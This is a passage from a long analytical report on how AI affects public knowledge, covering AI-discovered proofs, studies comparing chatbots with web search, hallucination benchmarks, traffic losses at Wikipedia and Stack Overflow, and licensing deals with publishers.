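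Even a written proof may not help readers much. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, read OpenAI's proof of it on the night of its release in October. In messages quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. But she also said it contained a completely new and bizarre code, a kind of mathematical construction. The written proof may also differ from the one a computer checked. Torres describes a paper showing that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't match the written proof the company published.

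An unexplained theorem is still useful. Many published results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold without the assumption. Anyone can build on them without understanding the 17 million lines, much as an engineer can use a formula without knowing how to derive it. But mathematicians also value a proof for the methods they can learn from it, and they haven't yet learned any from this one.

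OpenAI has more or less accepted this division. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize groups that will turn the manuscripts into understanding. The experts for the exponential time hypothesis include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three people who proposed it.

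### Who owns what AI discovers

Nobody can own a theorem, because copyright protects only the wording of a proof and patent law excludes abstract mathematics. American courts have held that even the wording is protected only if it has a human author. Once a company publishes a proof, the result is a public good. The company has then added to the commons that its models learned from, which is the reverse of enclosure. OpenAI has done this with several hundred results, putting the proofs in a public repository.

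The owner can decide whether and when to publish. PSI told Aaronson about its proof several weeks before the announcement, and he had to keep it secret while other people may still have been working on the problem. Alpöge discussed with Anthropic's leadership when he could announce his. These delays were short, and academics also hold back results until they are ready. But a company has little reason to hide a theorem, which brings it admiration and almost no revenue. A faster algorithm, a better battery material or an improved way to train models is worth more as a secret or a patent, and AI companies already keep most of what they know about training secret. If models make discoveries in those fields as they have in mathematics, the public may never hear about many of them. Companies' openness in the autumn is therefore weak evidence of how they will treat discoveries they can sell.

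A dispute over the Navier-Stokes result raised a different question of ownership. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its effort on September 1, after its researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at a cost in the "millions of dollars", so the prize money wasn't the motive. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working with Alpöge on closely related questions, publicly asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from them. OpenAI disputes his account, and no independent party has settled the matter.

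The news site TNW points out that researchers now have to consider whether a lab's tools are safe to use on unpublished work, and that for now they have only the lab's assurance. Sharing an idea with a colleague carries a similar risk, but a colleague can't assign 10,000 agents to it that afternoon. If researchers respond by keeping their ideas to themselves, the public literature will lose some of the half-finished work that both people and models build on.

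The cost also limits who can make discoveries of this kind. Anyone can read the published proofs, but most of the models that found them aren't available to everyone. PSI used one that the public can't buy, and few university departments could spend millions of dollars on one problem. This leaves a few companies to decide which questions the models work on.

Academics have done most of the explaining. Blanc and colleagues finished their account of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within a day of the announcement, with help from Anthropic's public models. Neither Anthropic nor PSI paid them, and they don't plan to publish the account in a journal. It is free to read online, but putting it there doesn't prevent an AI company from training its next model on it.

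## Do AI answers leave people better informed than search?

Information helps only the people who can use it or learn from it. A Manchester tenant who asks an AI assistant about a deposit gets an answer almost at once, but it may be wrong about the three-month deadline. Even if it is right, the tenant may not understand deposit disputes well enough to handle the next one alone. Researchers tend to measure only one of these outcomes (speed, accuracy or understanding), so two studies can seem to disagree about whether AI beats search when they are measuring different things.

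AI's clearest advantage is speed. Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked people to compare cars using either a search engine or a language model tool. People with the language model finished sooner and were about as accurate on routine questions. But when the model gave wrong figures, many people accepted them and did worse than those who had searched. It is much less clear whether assistants help people understand a subject.

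### Learning from a summary or from links

The largest set of experiments comes from Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, two marketing professors, who published seven in October 2025 with 10,462 participants in total. As Melumad explains in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, they randomly assigned people to learn about a practical subject, such as growing a vegetable garden, from ChatGPT or from the links in a Google search. Participants could take as long as they liked, and those using ChatGPT could ask it follow-up questions. Everyone then wrote advice on the subject for a friend.

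People who had used ChatGPT felt they had learned less than those who had used web search, and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Melumad and Yun then showed the advice to 1,501 other people without telling them where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these readers found the advice from ChatGPT users less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

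The gap remained when Melumad and Yun showed both groups the same facts, either in one summary or spread across separate links, so fewer or blander facts from ChatGPT don't fully explain it. Adding web links to the AI's answer didn't close the gap either, because people who already had a summary had little interest in the sources.

Melumad and Yun think people gain deeper knowledge by combining sources themselves. Suppose one gardening page says to plant tomatoes in mid-April, another says mid-May, and a third says to wait until the last frost. A reader who tries to reconcile them will work out that the date depends on the local climate, and may remember this because it took some effort. A summary can state the same rule in a sentence, but its reader has nothing to work out and is less likely to notice that the rule matters.

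The experiments have limits. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a real stake might have behaved differently. Written advice also depends on effort as well as knowledge, and someone who has just seen ChatGPT explain gardening in seconds may not see the point of writing a long letter about it.

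Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, found no such gap. They asked 194 people to research a debated proposal, such as banning bottled water, with either a search engine or a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against the proposal before and after their research. Search users listed an average of 2.58 new arguments and chatbot users 2.77. The quality of reasoning in their explanations was also nearly identical, at 2.85 and 2.82 on a scale from 0 to 4.

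This result doesn't prove that the two tools teach equally well. Given the margin of error, chatbot users could have learned 0.4 fewer arguments than search users on average, or 0.8 more. They also spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with about five and a half for search users, so they learned less per minute. And most people already know the arguments about school uniforms, another of the topics, so they had little to learn from either tool.

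Two smaller studies found either weak evidence in favor of search or no benefit from AI. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who studied with ChatGPT scored 11.62 on a knowledge test, compared with 12.86 for people who used Google. The reported p-value of 0.069 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse on a question about interpreting a nutrition label, but with only about 15 people in each group, a difference on one question could easily be chance. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students wrote essays on how the internet and the power grid work, before and after studying one topic with ChatGPT and the other with Google. The ChatGPT sessions seemed richer but didn't lead to better learning.

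Such comparisons are becoming harder to run, because search engines now write answers and chatbots now search the web. Most of these experiments therefore compare AI with a kind of search that is disappearing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave chatbot users a button for checking answers by web search. It first opened a version of DuckDuckGo without AI summaries, but people in the pilot gave up on the button and went to Google. The researchers then switched to Google's plain list of links, and had to keep watching for changes in its layout.

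### After the assistant is gone

Most of these studies test people minutes after they finish reading. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, also tested their participants ten days later. In the study, 961 American adults judged whether claims about politics, health and world affairs were true. One group got an AI verdict with its evidence. Another used the same AI system to explore the evidence and reach their own verdict. A third group checked the claims themselves, and a control group read unrelated news. At the ten-day test, everyone judged the claims without help.

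| | Correct straight after | Ten days later, same claims | Ten days later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI verdict with evidence** | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| **AI guidance without a verdict** | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| **Own search** | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |
| **Unrelated news** | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

The AI system helped most at the time. People who saw its verdicts were about 25 percentage points ahead of the control group, and about a third of that lead remained on the same claims ten days later. On new claims they did no better than people who had only read the news, so they hadn't learned how to check a claim.

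The strong result for people who searched on their own is much weaker evidence for search than it appears. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later, without random assignment, and only 46% of its members came back for the second session, compared with roughly 70% of the others. Those who returned may have been unusually skilled or motivated. The instructions also let them use any tool they normally would, which for some people presumably included a chatbot. They judged new claims with no tool better than they had judged the first ones with the whole internet, and it is hard to believe that a few minutes of searching caused that improvement.

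School students show a similar pattern. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students who had only their notes and textbook, but 17% lower on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss, whereas withholding the verdict had no lasting benefit in Churina and colleagues' study. Perhaps the chatbot's style matters less than practising the skill needed later, as these students did.

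### How often the answers are wrong

An answer that a user learns thoroughly can also be wrong. In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to a summary by the chart site Voronoi, the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases.

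That figure is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, not the share that were false. Missing or misleading sources were the most common problem, at 31%. About 20% of answers had major problems with accuracy, some because the information was out of date. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, which raised the average. The companies have replaced their models several times since the test, and the rates are probably lower now. The journalists didn't judge ordinary search results in the same way, so the test can't show whether someone would have been better informed by using Google.

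A March 2025 citation test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University offers a rough comparison between AI tools and search. The center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and its publisher. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The center had deliberately chosen excerpts that Google could trace to the original within its first three results. The task is unusual and well suited to search, but readers who rely on links to check answers need those links to be right.

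The most quoted figures in autumn 2026 come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. The test penalizes a model for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most earlier tests encouraged guessing, since a guess could only help a model's score.

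The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know will have a high rate even if it knows nearly everything. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21 in every hundred that it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, on an earlier version of the test with some easier questions.

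| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2, autumn 2026** | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| **GPT-5.5, April 2026** | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| **An invented cautious model** | 50 | 2 | 48 | 4% |

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the hallucination rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The 59% is not the share of Astra's answers that are made up, and only Fable 5.2 answered more of the test's questions correctly. A version of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, mistakenly described that model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, but its share of wrong answers among all questions must be lower.

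The rate still matters to users, because a guess looks just like a well-founded answer. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of Fable 5.2's answers and about 39% of GPT-5.5's were wrong. But the questions are meant to be hard, and the test measures what a model can recall from training. An assistant that searches the web first will often avoid guessing, though it may then rely on a bad page, as ScottAI did with the seven-year-old article about audiobooks.

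### One answer instead of several sources

Even if every AI answer were correct, users might miss things they would have found by searching. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Public Knowledge*, Dirk Spennemann argues that search results make people choose what to read, and that the pages they open contain things they didn't ask about. Reading several pages can change how they see the question and lead them to ask new ones. An assistant gives one answer fitted to the question, and asking again produces much the same answer. Spennemann predicts that most people will accept these answers without checking, until the answers become common knowledge. He calls the paper a polemic and offers no experiment to support his argument.

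Churina and colleagues checked ten claims with several tools. Perplexity judged one of them, a viral hoax, to be true, while ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode correctly rejected it. Someone who asked only Perplexity would have had no sign that other tools disagreed. Ordinary Google search gave no clear verdict, which is less convenient but might have made a careful person suspicious.

One reply is that few people compared sources before AI. Spennemann accepts that most searches end on the first page of results. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment, search users who were paid to research a subject averaged only 4.2 queries and clicks combined. Everyone had to enter at least one query, so on average they opened about three pages at most. About two thirds of both search and chatbot users kept exactly the same opinion afterwards, which suggests that a few web pages didn't change opinions any more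 than a chatbot did.

Comparing sources doesn't always help people either. Churina and colleagues cite research in which searching online to check a false claim made people more likely to believe it. In their own preliminary interviews, many people who tried to check claims without help gave up within five minutes. One complained of "too much information with no clear path forward".

AI use may lead people to explore more of the web. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that language model use was associated with greater individual exploration in people's browsing. But curious people may be quicker to take up AI, so the association doesn't show that AI caused the exploration.

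The reply works well against Spennemann's picture of a public that used to weigh the evidence, but less well against Melumad and Yun, whose participants learned more from links when they did read them. The loss therefore falls mainly on people who would have read several pages and now read one answer. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people that is. An assistant can also set out the disagreement, for instance by explaining how a landlords' association would describe fair wear and tear, but the tenant has to know there is another side to ask about.

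### When access becomes knowledge

People are most likely to gain knowledge from an AI answer when they can test it or already know something about the subject. A programmer who runs the suggested code finds out within seconds whether it works, and may learn why it failed by asking about the error. An experienced nurse will probably notice if an assistant gets a common dose wrong. David and Foray make the same point about the technician and the manual.

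Many tasks don't require understanding. A tenant who will dispute one deposit in a lifetime mainly needs a good letter and the right deadline, and might reasonably prefer not to study housing law. But a student or trainee solicitor needs to be able to do it again without help, so an assistant that supplies the finished letter doesn't teach them well, even if the letter is excellent. User satisfaction won't show whether someone has learned. In a field experiment, hiding AI Overviews left people about as satisfied as before.

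The experiments provide little evidence about the people most important to the argument that AI widens access. Churina and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States. Most of Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's participants lived in sub-Saharan Africa, but English was their main language and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree. All of these people could use a search engine well enough to make it a fair alternative. Someone who reads only Burmese, or who struggles with official prose, may get little from a page of links. A shallow but correct answer could help that person much more, but none of these studies has tested this.

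## What happens to the websites and communities that AI answers draw on

A tenant who reads an assistant's answer about a deposit dispute may never visit the housing charity whose page supplied the facts. The charity paid someone to write that page, and it may depend on visitors for donations or advertising income. The harm depends on how many visitors it loses and how much of that loss AI caused. Researchers have measured this fairly well for Google's AI Overviews, but less well for chatbots.

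### What search engines gave back

Search engines have always copied websites' pages, and site owners allowed it without a signed agreement because the engines sent them visitors. Wikipedia benefited more than almost any other site. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, describe a cycle in which volunteers wrote articles, Google ranked them near the top, and searchers visited the site. A few of those searchers became editors, and others donated after seeing the fundraising banners.

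By 2008 most of Wikipedia's traffic came from Google. Google benefited too, because Wikipedia made its search results more useful. Over the years Google gave more than $10 million to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, but these were gifts, and the Foundation had no agreement to enforce if Google changed its results page.

Google copied 2 pages for every visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, 6 in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025, according to data that Tarkowski and Valdelli cite from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The ratio would also rise if Google crawled more pages while sending the same number of visitors, so it doesn't measure how many visits publishers lost.

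### The paradox of reuse

In 2012 Google launched its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts drawn partly from Wikipedia, and began showing those facts in boxes on the results page. Someone who searched for the height of Mount Fuji no longer had to click through to a website. Wikipedia's license allows this reuse, and its volunteers want knowledge to spread, so in one sense the boxes were a success for them.

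In *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*, the blogger nmvg traces the worry about the websites and communities behind AI answers to a 2015 talk by Dario Taraborelli, who then led research at the Wikimedia Foundation.

1. Google shows a fact from Wikipedia, so fewer people visit the article.
2. With fewer visitors, fewer people correct a mistake, become regular editors or donate.
3. The articles get worse, or go out of date.
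4. Google's boxes get worse too, because they depend on the articles.

Taraborelli described a "paradox of reuse" in which the more widely others reuse a source, the fewer visitors, contributors and donors it may get. Vincent and Pham recall that the concern was partly about Google sometimes quoting Wikipedia without naming it.

Wikipedia's readership held up for the rest of the decade, despite fears that it would collapse. One likely reason is that the boxes gave only simple facts, such as heights and birthdays. A person who wanted to know how Mount Fuji last erupted, and what happened to the villages around it, still needed the article. An AI Overview can answer that question too, so the first step of the argument is much stronger than it was in 2015.

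News publishers had made a similar complaint about aggregators, but in two cases that researchers studied, Google News had been sending publishers readers they wouldn't otherwise have had. After Spain passed a law in 2014 that would have made aggregators pay for news extracts, Google closed Google News there. Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil (2020) found that daily visits to Spanish news sites then fell by between 8% and 14%, and that smaller outlets lost the most. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) studied a period when Google News carried no Associated Press articles, and found that other publishers lost traffic.

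Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* that these results are a poor guide to AI Overviews. An aggregator shows a headline and perhaps a sentence, and the reader has to click for the rest, while an AI Overview puts the answer above the links.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

The best evidence on AI Overviews comes from a field experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran in January and February 2026 and reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They used Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit 1,065 Americans who browsed with Chrome on a desktop computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

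The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed any AI Overview before they saw it and moved the rest of the page up. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode every time they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Agarwal and Sen posted their results in April and revised them in June. The June figures, which PPC Land reports, differ slightly from the more widely quoted April ones.

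| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of searches for which Google produced an AI Overview | 42% | 41% |
| Clicks to outside websites per affected search, summary shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks to outside websites per affected search, summary hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks when the summary appeared | 38% | 39.8% |
| Increase in searches with no click to an outside website | 33% | 34.5% |

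The 39.8% loss applies only to searches that produced a summary. Of 100 ordinary searches, 41 produce one, and each summary reduces clicks to outside websites by about 0.25 on average, for a total loss of about 10 clicks. People who saw Google as usual made about 53 clicks per 100 searches, so they would have made roughly 63 without the summaries. The loss across all searches is therefore about 16%.

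A site's loss depends on why people are searching. Informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, showed a large effect. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something, though they had less data on those searches. A dictionary is therefore probably much more exposed than a bank. The top result, directly below the summary, lost the most. Summaries that Google placed lower down the page had no measurable effect.

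Before this experiment, researchers mostly compared searches that produced a summary with searches that didn't. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on results about half as often when a summary appeared. But the searches that trigger summaries may be ones that would have drawn few clicks anyway. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people whose summaries were hidden clicked 0.61 times per search that would have produced one, almost as often as ordinary users clicked on searches that never produced a summary (0.63). In this sample, the type of search explained very little of the gap.

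People clicked on advertisements about equally often with and without the summaries, so Google seems to have kept its advertising clicks while other websites lost visits. But participants clicked on an advertisement only about twice in every 100 affected searches, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. Links inside the summaries replaced few of the lost visits, accounting for about 8% of clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen.

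Participants rated their overall satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5 whether or not they saw the summaries, and their ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were also nearly the same. Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take traffic from publishers without measurably improving search. That seems right for what they measured, but a rating at the end of two weeks is a rough measure. People who saw the summaries were just as satisfied after opening fewer pages, so they may have saved a little time. Still, hardly anyone noticed when the summaries were gone, which suggests they weren't a great improvement.

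The results for AI Mode are much less reliable. People in that group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for ordinary users, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many removed the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed presumably minded AI Mode least, so the ratings may understate how much the average person dislikes it. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, which would tend to overstate how often AI Mode sends people to websites.

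The main comparison has limits too. It covers only desktop computers, although people do much of their searching on phones, and two weeks is too short for habits to change much. The extension couldn't restore the older answer boxes that Google might have shown in place of a summary, so the comparison page may have sent more visitors to websites than the real Google of 2023 did. The experiment also can't measure how many people have stopped using Google for some questions and ask ChatGPT instead.

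### Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes detailed traffic figures, so anyone can study how its traffic has changed. Google turned on AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024 and in other countries later. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, at the University of Washington, used this gap to compare search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same with French. They chose these languages because English Wikipedia has many American readers, while the German and French editions have few. If English articles had lost 8% of their search visits and the German versions 3%, for example, they would have attributed about 5 percentage points of the loss to AI Overviews.

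In the latest version of their paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan find that English Wikipedia lost 5.45% of its search visits relative to the German edition and 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. They estimate that a site with advertisements would lose between $11 million and $37 million a year from the same drop. Wikipedia has no advertisements, so it loses potential editors and donors instead.

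This estimate depends heavily on the comparison languages. An April version of the paper compared page views in English with those in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, and put the loss at about 15%. Even in the newer data, a comparison with Japanese alone gives 16.5%. German and French readers are probably a better match for English ones, and the German and French results agree, but nobody can observe what English Wikipedia's traffic would have been without the summaries. According to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, Google disputes the paper's measure of referrals.

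The 5% fall is compatible with Agarwal and Sen's 39.8%, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Suppose 40% of the search visits came from Americans, 30% of their searches produced a summary, and each summary cut clicks by 40%. Total search visits would then fall by 4.8%. These inputs are invented but plausible.

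Human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower from March to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to corrected figures reported by Search Engine Journal. In the spring of 2025 the site had seemed to be gaining readers, many of them apparently in Brazil. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation found that much of the increase came from bots disguised as people, so they improved their detection methods and reclassified the traffic for those six months. If disguised bots were already common in 2024 and the Foundation had counted them as people, the true fall was smaller.

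The figures have worsened since. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views in the first five months of 2026 were down by an average of 11.7%. May 2026 had 12.4 billion views, the fewest of any month since the Foundation began collecting the data in 2015. Several percentages are now cited as the measure of Wikipedia's losses, and they measure different things.

| What fell | By how much | Period |
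|---|---|---|
| Search visits to English Wikipedia, relative to German and French | about 5% | after May 2024 |
| Human page views, all languages | about 8% | 2025, against 2024 |
| Human page views, all languages | 11.7% | January to May 2026, against a year earlier |
| Visits from Google | 22% | 2022 to 2025 |
| All visits, as Similarweb estimates them | 23% | 2022 to 2025 |

Only the first row isolates the effect of AI Overviews. Compared with the 22% fall in visits from Google, it suggests that the summaries caused perhaps a quarter of that loss. Their share of the loss has probably grown, because Google has extended them to many more countries and searches. Search accounts for nearly all of Wikipedia's lost traffic, so the rest of the loss must come from people who search less or who find what they want elsewhere on the results page.

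Some of those people have surely moved to chatbots, but the early evidence was weak. Researchers at King's College London found no sign that people used Wikipedia less after ChatGPT appeared, though its readership grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews the studies since then and concludes that they "loosely suggest" a decrease in use. Articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write tended to lose more views than others.

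People are visiting less while bots are visiting more, and bot traffic tends to cost more to serve. Bots now account for about 35% of Wikipedia's traffic but 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve, so a bot's request is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. Human readers mostly want popular pages, and Wikipedia keeps copies of those on servers close to them. Crawlers fetch everything, including obscure pages that only the main data centers hold.

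The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) isn't planning for a recovery, and describes the decline as "a structural shift" in its April summary of the draft plan for 2026–27. One of the plan's measures of success is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write. The Foundation has said it fears that a site with fewer visitors will have fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported.

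### Stack Overflow

Chatbots affected Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, sooner and far more severely. ChatGPT could explain a common error within seconds, even if many people had asked about it before, while Stack Overflow's moderators often closed such questions as duplicates.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) estimated in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that activity on Stack Overflow fell 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT would have affected less. These were a Russian and a Chinese site for programmers, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in either country, and mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. The researchers consider 25% a minimum, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison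 sites too.

The site seems to have lost more than its most repetitive questions, whose loss would have done little harm. Votes on new posts hardly changed, and experienced members cut back about as much as newcomers. The drop was larger for the most widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT handled best.

Nobody could repeat that comparison today, because current models are excellent at mathematics, but the decline is now so large that a comparison is hardly needed. Users asked about 110,000 questions on Stack Overflow in November 2022 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, a fall of roughly 96%. The site had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT, from a peak of about 200,000 questions a month in 2014. If it had kept shrinking at that pace, it would still have received around 90,000 in December 2025, so the earlier decline explains only a small part of the fall.

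The old answers are still online, and the company that owns the site has other income, including fees from AI companies. But people have nearly stopped asking and answering new questions there. Many of the questions they would have posted now go to coding agents, whose sessions stay private.

Other communities have held up better. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) found that Stack Overflow lost visits and questions after ChatGPT appeared, but that Reddit's forums for programmers showed no comparable decline. They suggest that people also go to Reddit for social contact. Stack Overflow discouraged small talk and tried to be an archive of questions and answers, which is close to what a chatbot provides. UCLA Anderson Review observes that the sites that visibly suffered in 2023 were those whose whole function AI could replace, and names Stack Overflow and the homework-help company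 Chegg. These sites also served programmers and students, who took up chatbots first. AI Overviews reach people who have never opened a chatbot, which may explain why the losses spread to more sites from 2024.

### Google's reply and other causes

Google denies that its AI features are hurting the web. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had been fairly stable over the previous year and that the quality of those clicks had improved. Another executive, Nick Fox, said that "from our point of view the web is thriving". The company dismissed Pew's finding as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

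Google has not published the data behind Reid's claim, and Similarweb's figures suggest a different trend. It estimated that search traffic worldwide fell 15% in the year to mid-2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). DMG Media, which owns MailOnline, told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by 89%, DIGIT reports. That is more than double the fall Agarwal and Sen found for the average affected search. Publishers have as much reason to exaggerate the problem as Google has to play it down.

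Even if Reid's claim is true, the complaint could still hold. If the number of searches grows each year while total clicks stay flat, the average search leads to fewer website visits.

Google also argues that people search more when they get better answers. It said in May 2025 that AI Overviews had increased use of Google by more than 10% for the kinds of searches that show them, in large markets such as the United States and India. That wouldn't make up for the lost clicks, because on Agarwal and Sen's figures people would have to run about 68% more of those searches to produce as many clicks as before. Their own estimate of the effect on searching is imprecise. Hiding the summaries might have cut the number of searches by as much as 22% or raised it by as much as 12%. But they also found that the average person made about 51 clicks to outside websites over two weeks with the summaries and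 about 60 without them.

Agarwal and Sen also found no support for Google's claim about quality. The groups didn't differ in how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. Agarwal and Sen didn't measure purchases or subscriptions, which matter more to many publishers, so Google could still be right about those.

Reid's most plausible point is that people's tastes are changing and traffic is moving between sites. She said people increasingly look for forums, videos and podcasts. Google's summaries also often cite forums and videos. Among the ten sources that AI Overviews cite most, Reddit receives 21.0% of the citations, YouTube 18.8% and Wikipedia only 5.7%, according to an analysis by the firm Profound, reported by Search Engine Journal. Google owns YouTube, so some of this traffic moves from other people's sites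 to its own.

Social video is a serious rival explanation for Wikipedia's decline. Marshall Miller, who announced the 8% fall for the Foundation, blamed social media as well as AI. An essay in The Signpost (2026) argues that younger people scroll instead of searching, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". It reports that monthly account registrations fell from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. These two figures don't show how much of the drop came before ChatGPT. However, Wikipedia has stayed almost entirely text while its potential readers turned to video.

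A change in taste could explain much of a ten-year decline, but not Agarwal and Sen's result, because they assigned people to the groups at random and both groups lived through the same two weeks. The click figures that Google now gives website owners won't resolve the argument either, because they show how many clicks the AI features send but not how many the site would have received without them. Google could find that out by hiding the summaries from a random sample of its users, on phones as well as computers and for a year instead of two weeks.

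## Who is paid when AI answers from public sources

A website that loses visitors to AI answers could still be better off if the AI company paid it enough. Suppose a cleaning firm buys an advertisement beside the AI's answer to the Manchester tenant about the deposit. The AI company spends the money on computing power and staff. The housing charity whose page supplied the facts gets a share only if it has a contract with the company, and hardly any charities do.

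AI companies mostly sign contracts with content owners who can sue them or withhold something the companies want. How much a source contributes to the answers seems to matter less. The owner who signs is often not the person who wrote the text.

| Kind of source | Who makes the deal | Who gets the money | What the writer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large news publisher** | The publisher | The publisher | Usually just a salary |
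| **Platform for users' posts** | The platform | The platform | Nothing |
| **Academic publisher** | The publisher | The publisher | Sometimes a royalty on a book, almost never on an article |
| **Wikipedia** | The Wikimedia Foundation | The Foundation | Nothing |
| **Small website** | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
| **Public body** | Usually nobody | Usually nobody | A salary |

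### Publishers, platforms and journals

In May 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, agreed to let OpenAI use its current and archived articles for five years. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million, including credits for OpenAI's products. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but licenses its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year.

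The sums AI companies pay to license articles are a poor measure of how useful the articles are to a model, because the companies are also buying protection from lawsuits. A local newspaper that can't afford years of litigation has less bargaining power, even if assistants use its pages just as often.

Journalists generally have no say in such deals because their employers own what they write. Most get nothing beyond their pay, though the income from the deals may help keep them employed. The French newspaper Le Monde, however, has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of this income.

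Platforms sell text that their users wrote without pay. Before going public in early 2024, Reddit disclosed data contracts worth $203 million in total over two to three years. Users keep the copyright in their posts, but Reddit's terms let the company license those posts to others, and users get none of the money. Reddit let some longtime users and moderators buy shares at the offering price, but this helped only those with money to invest.

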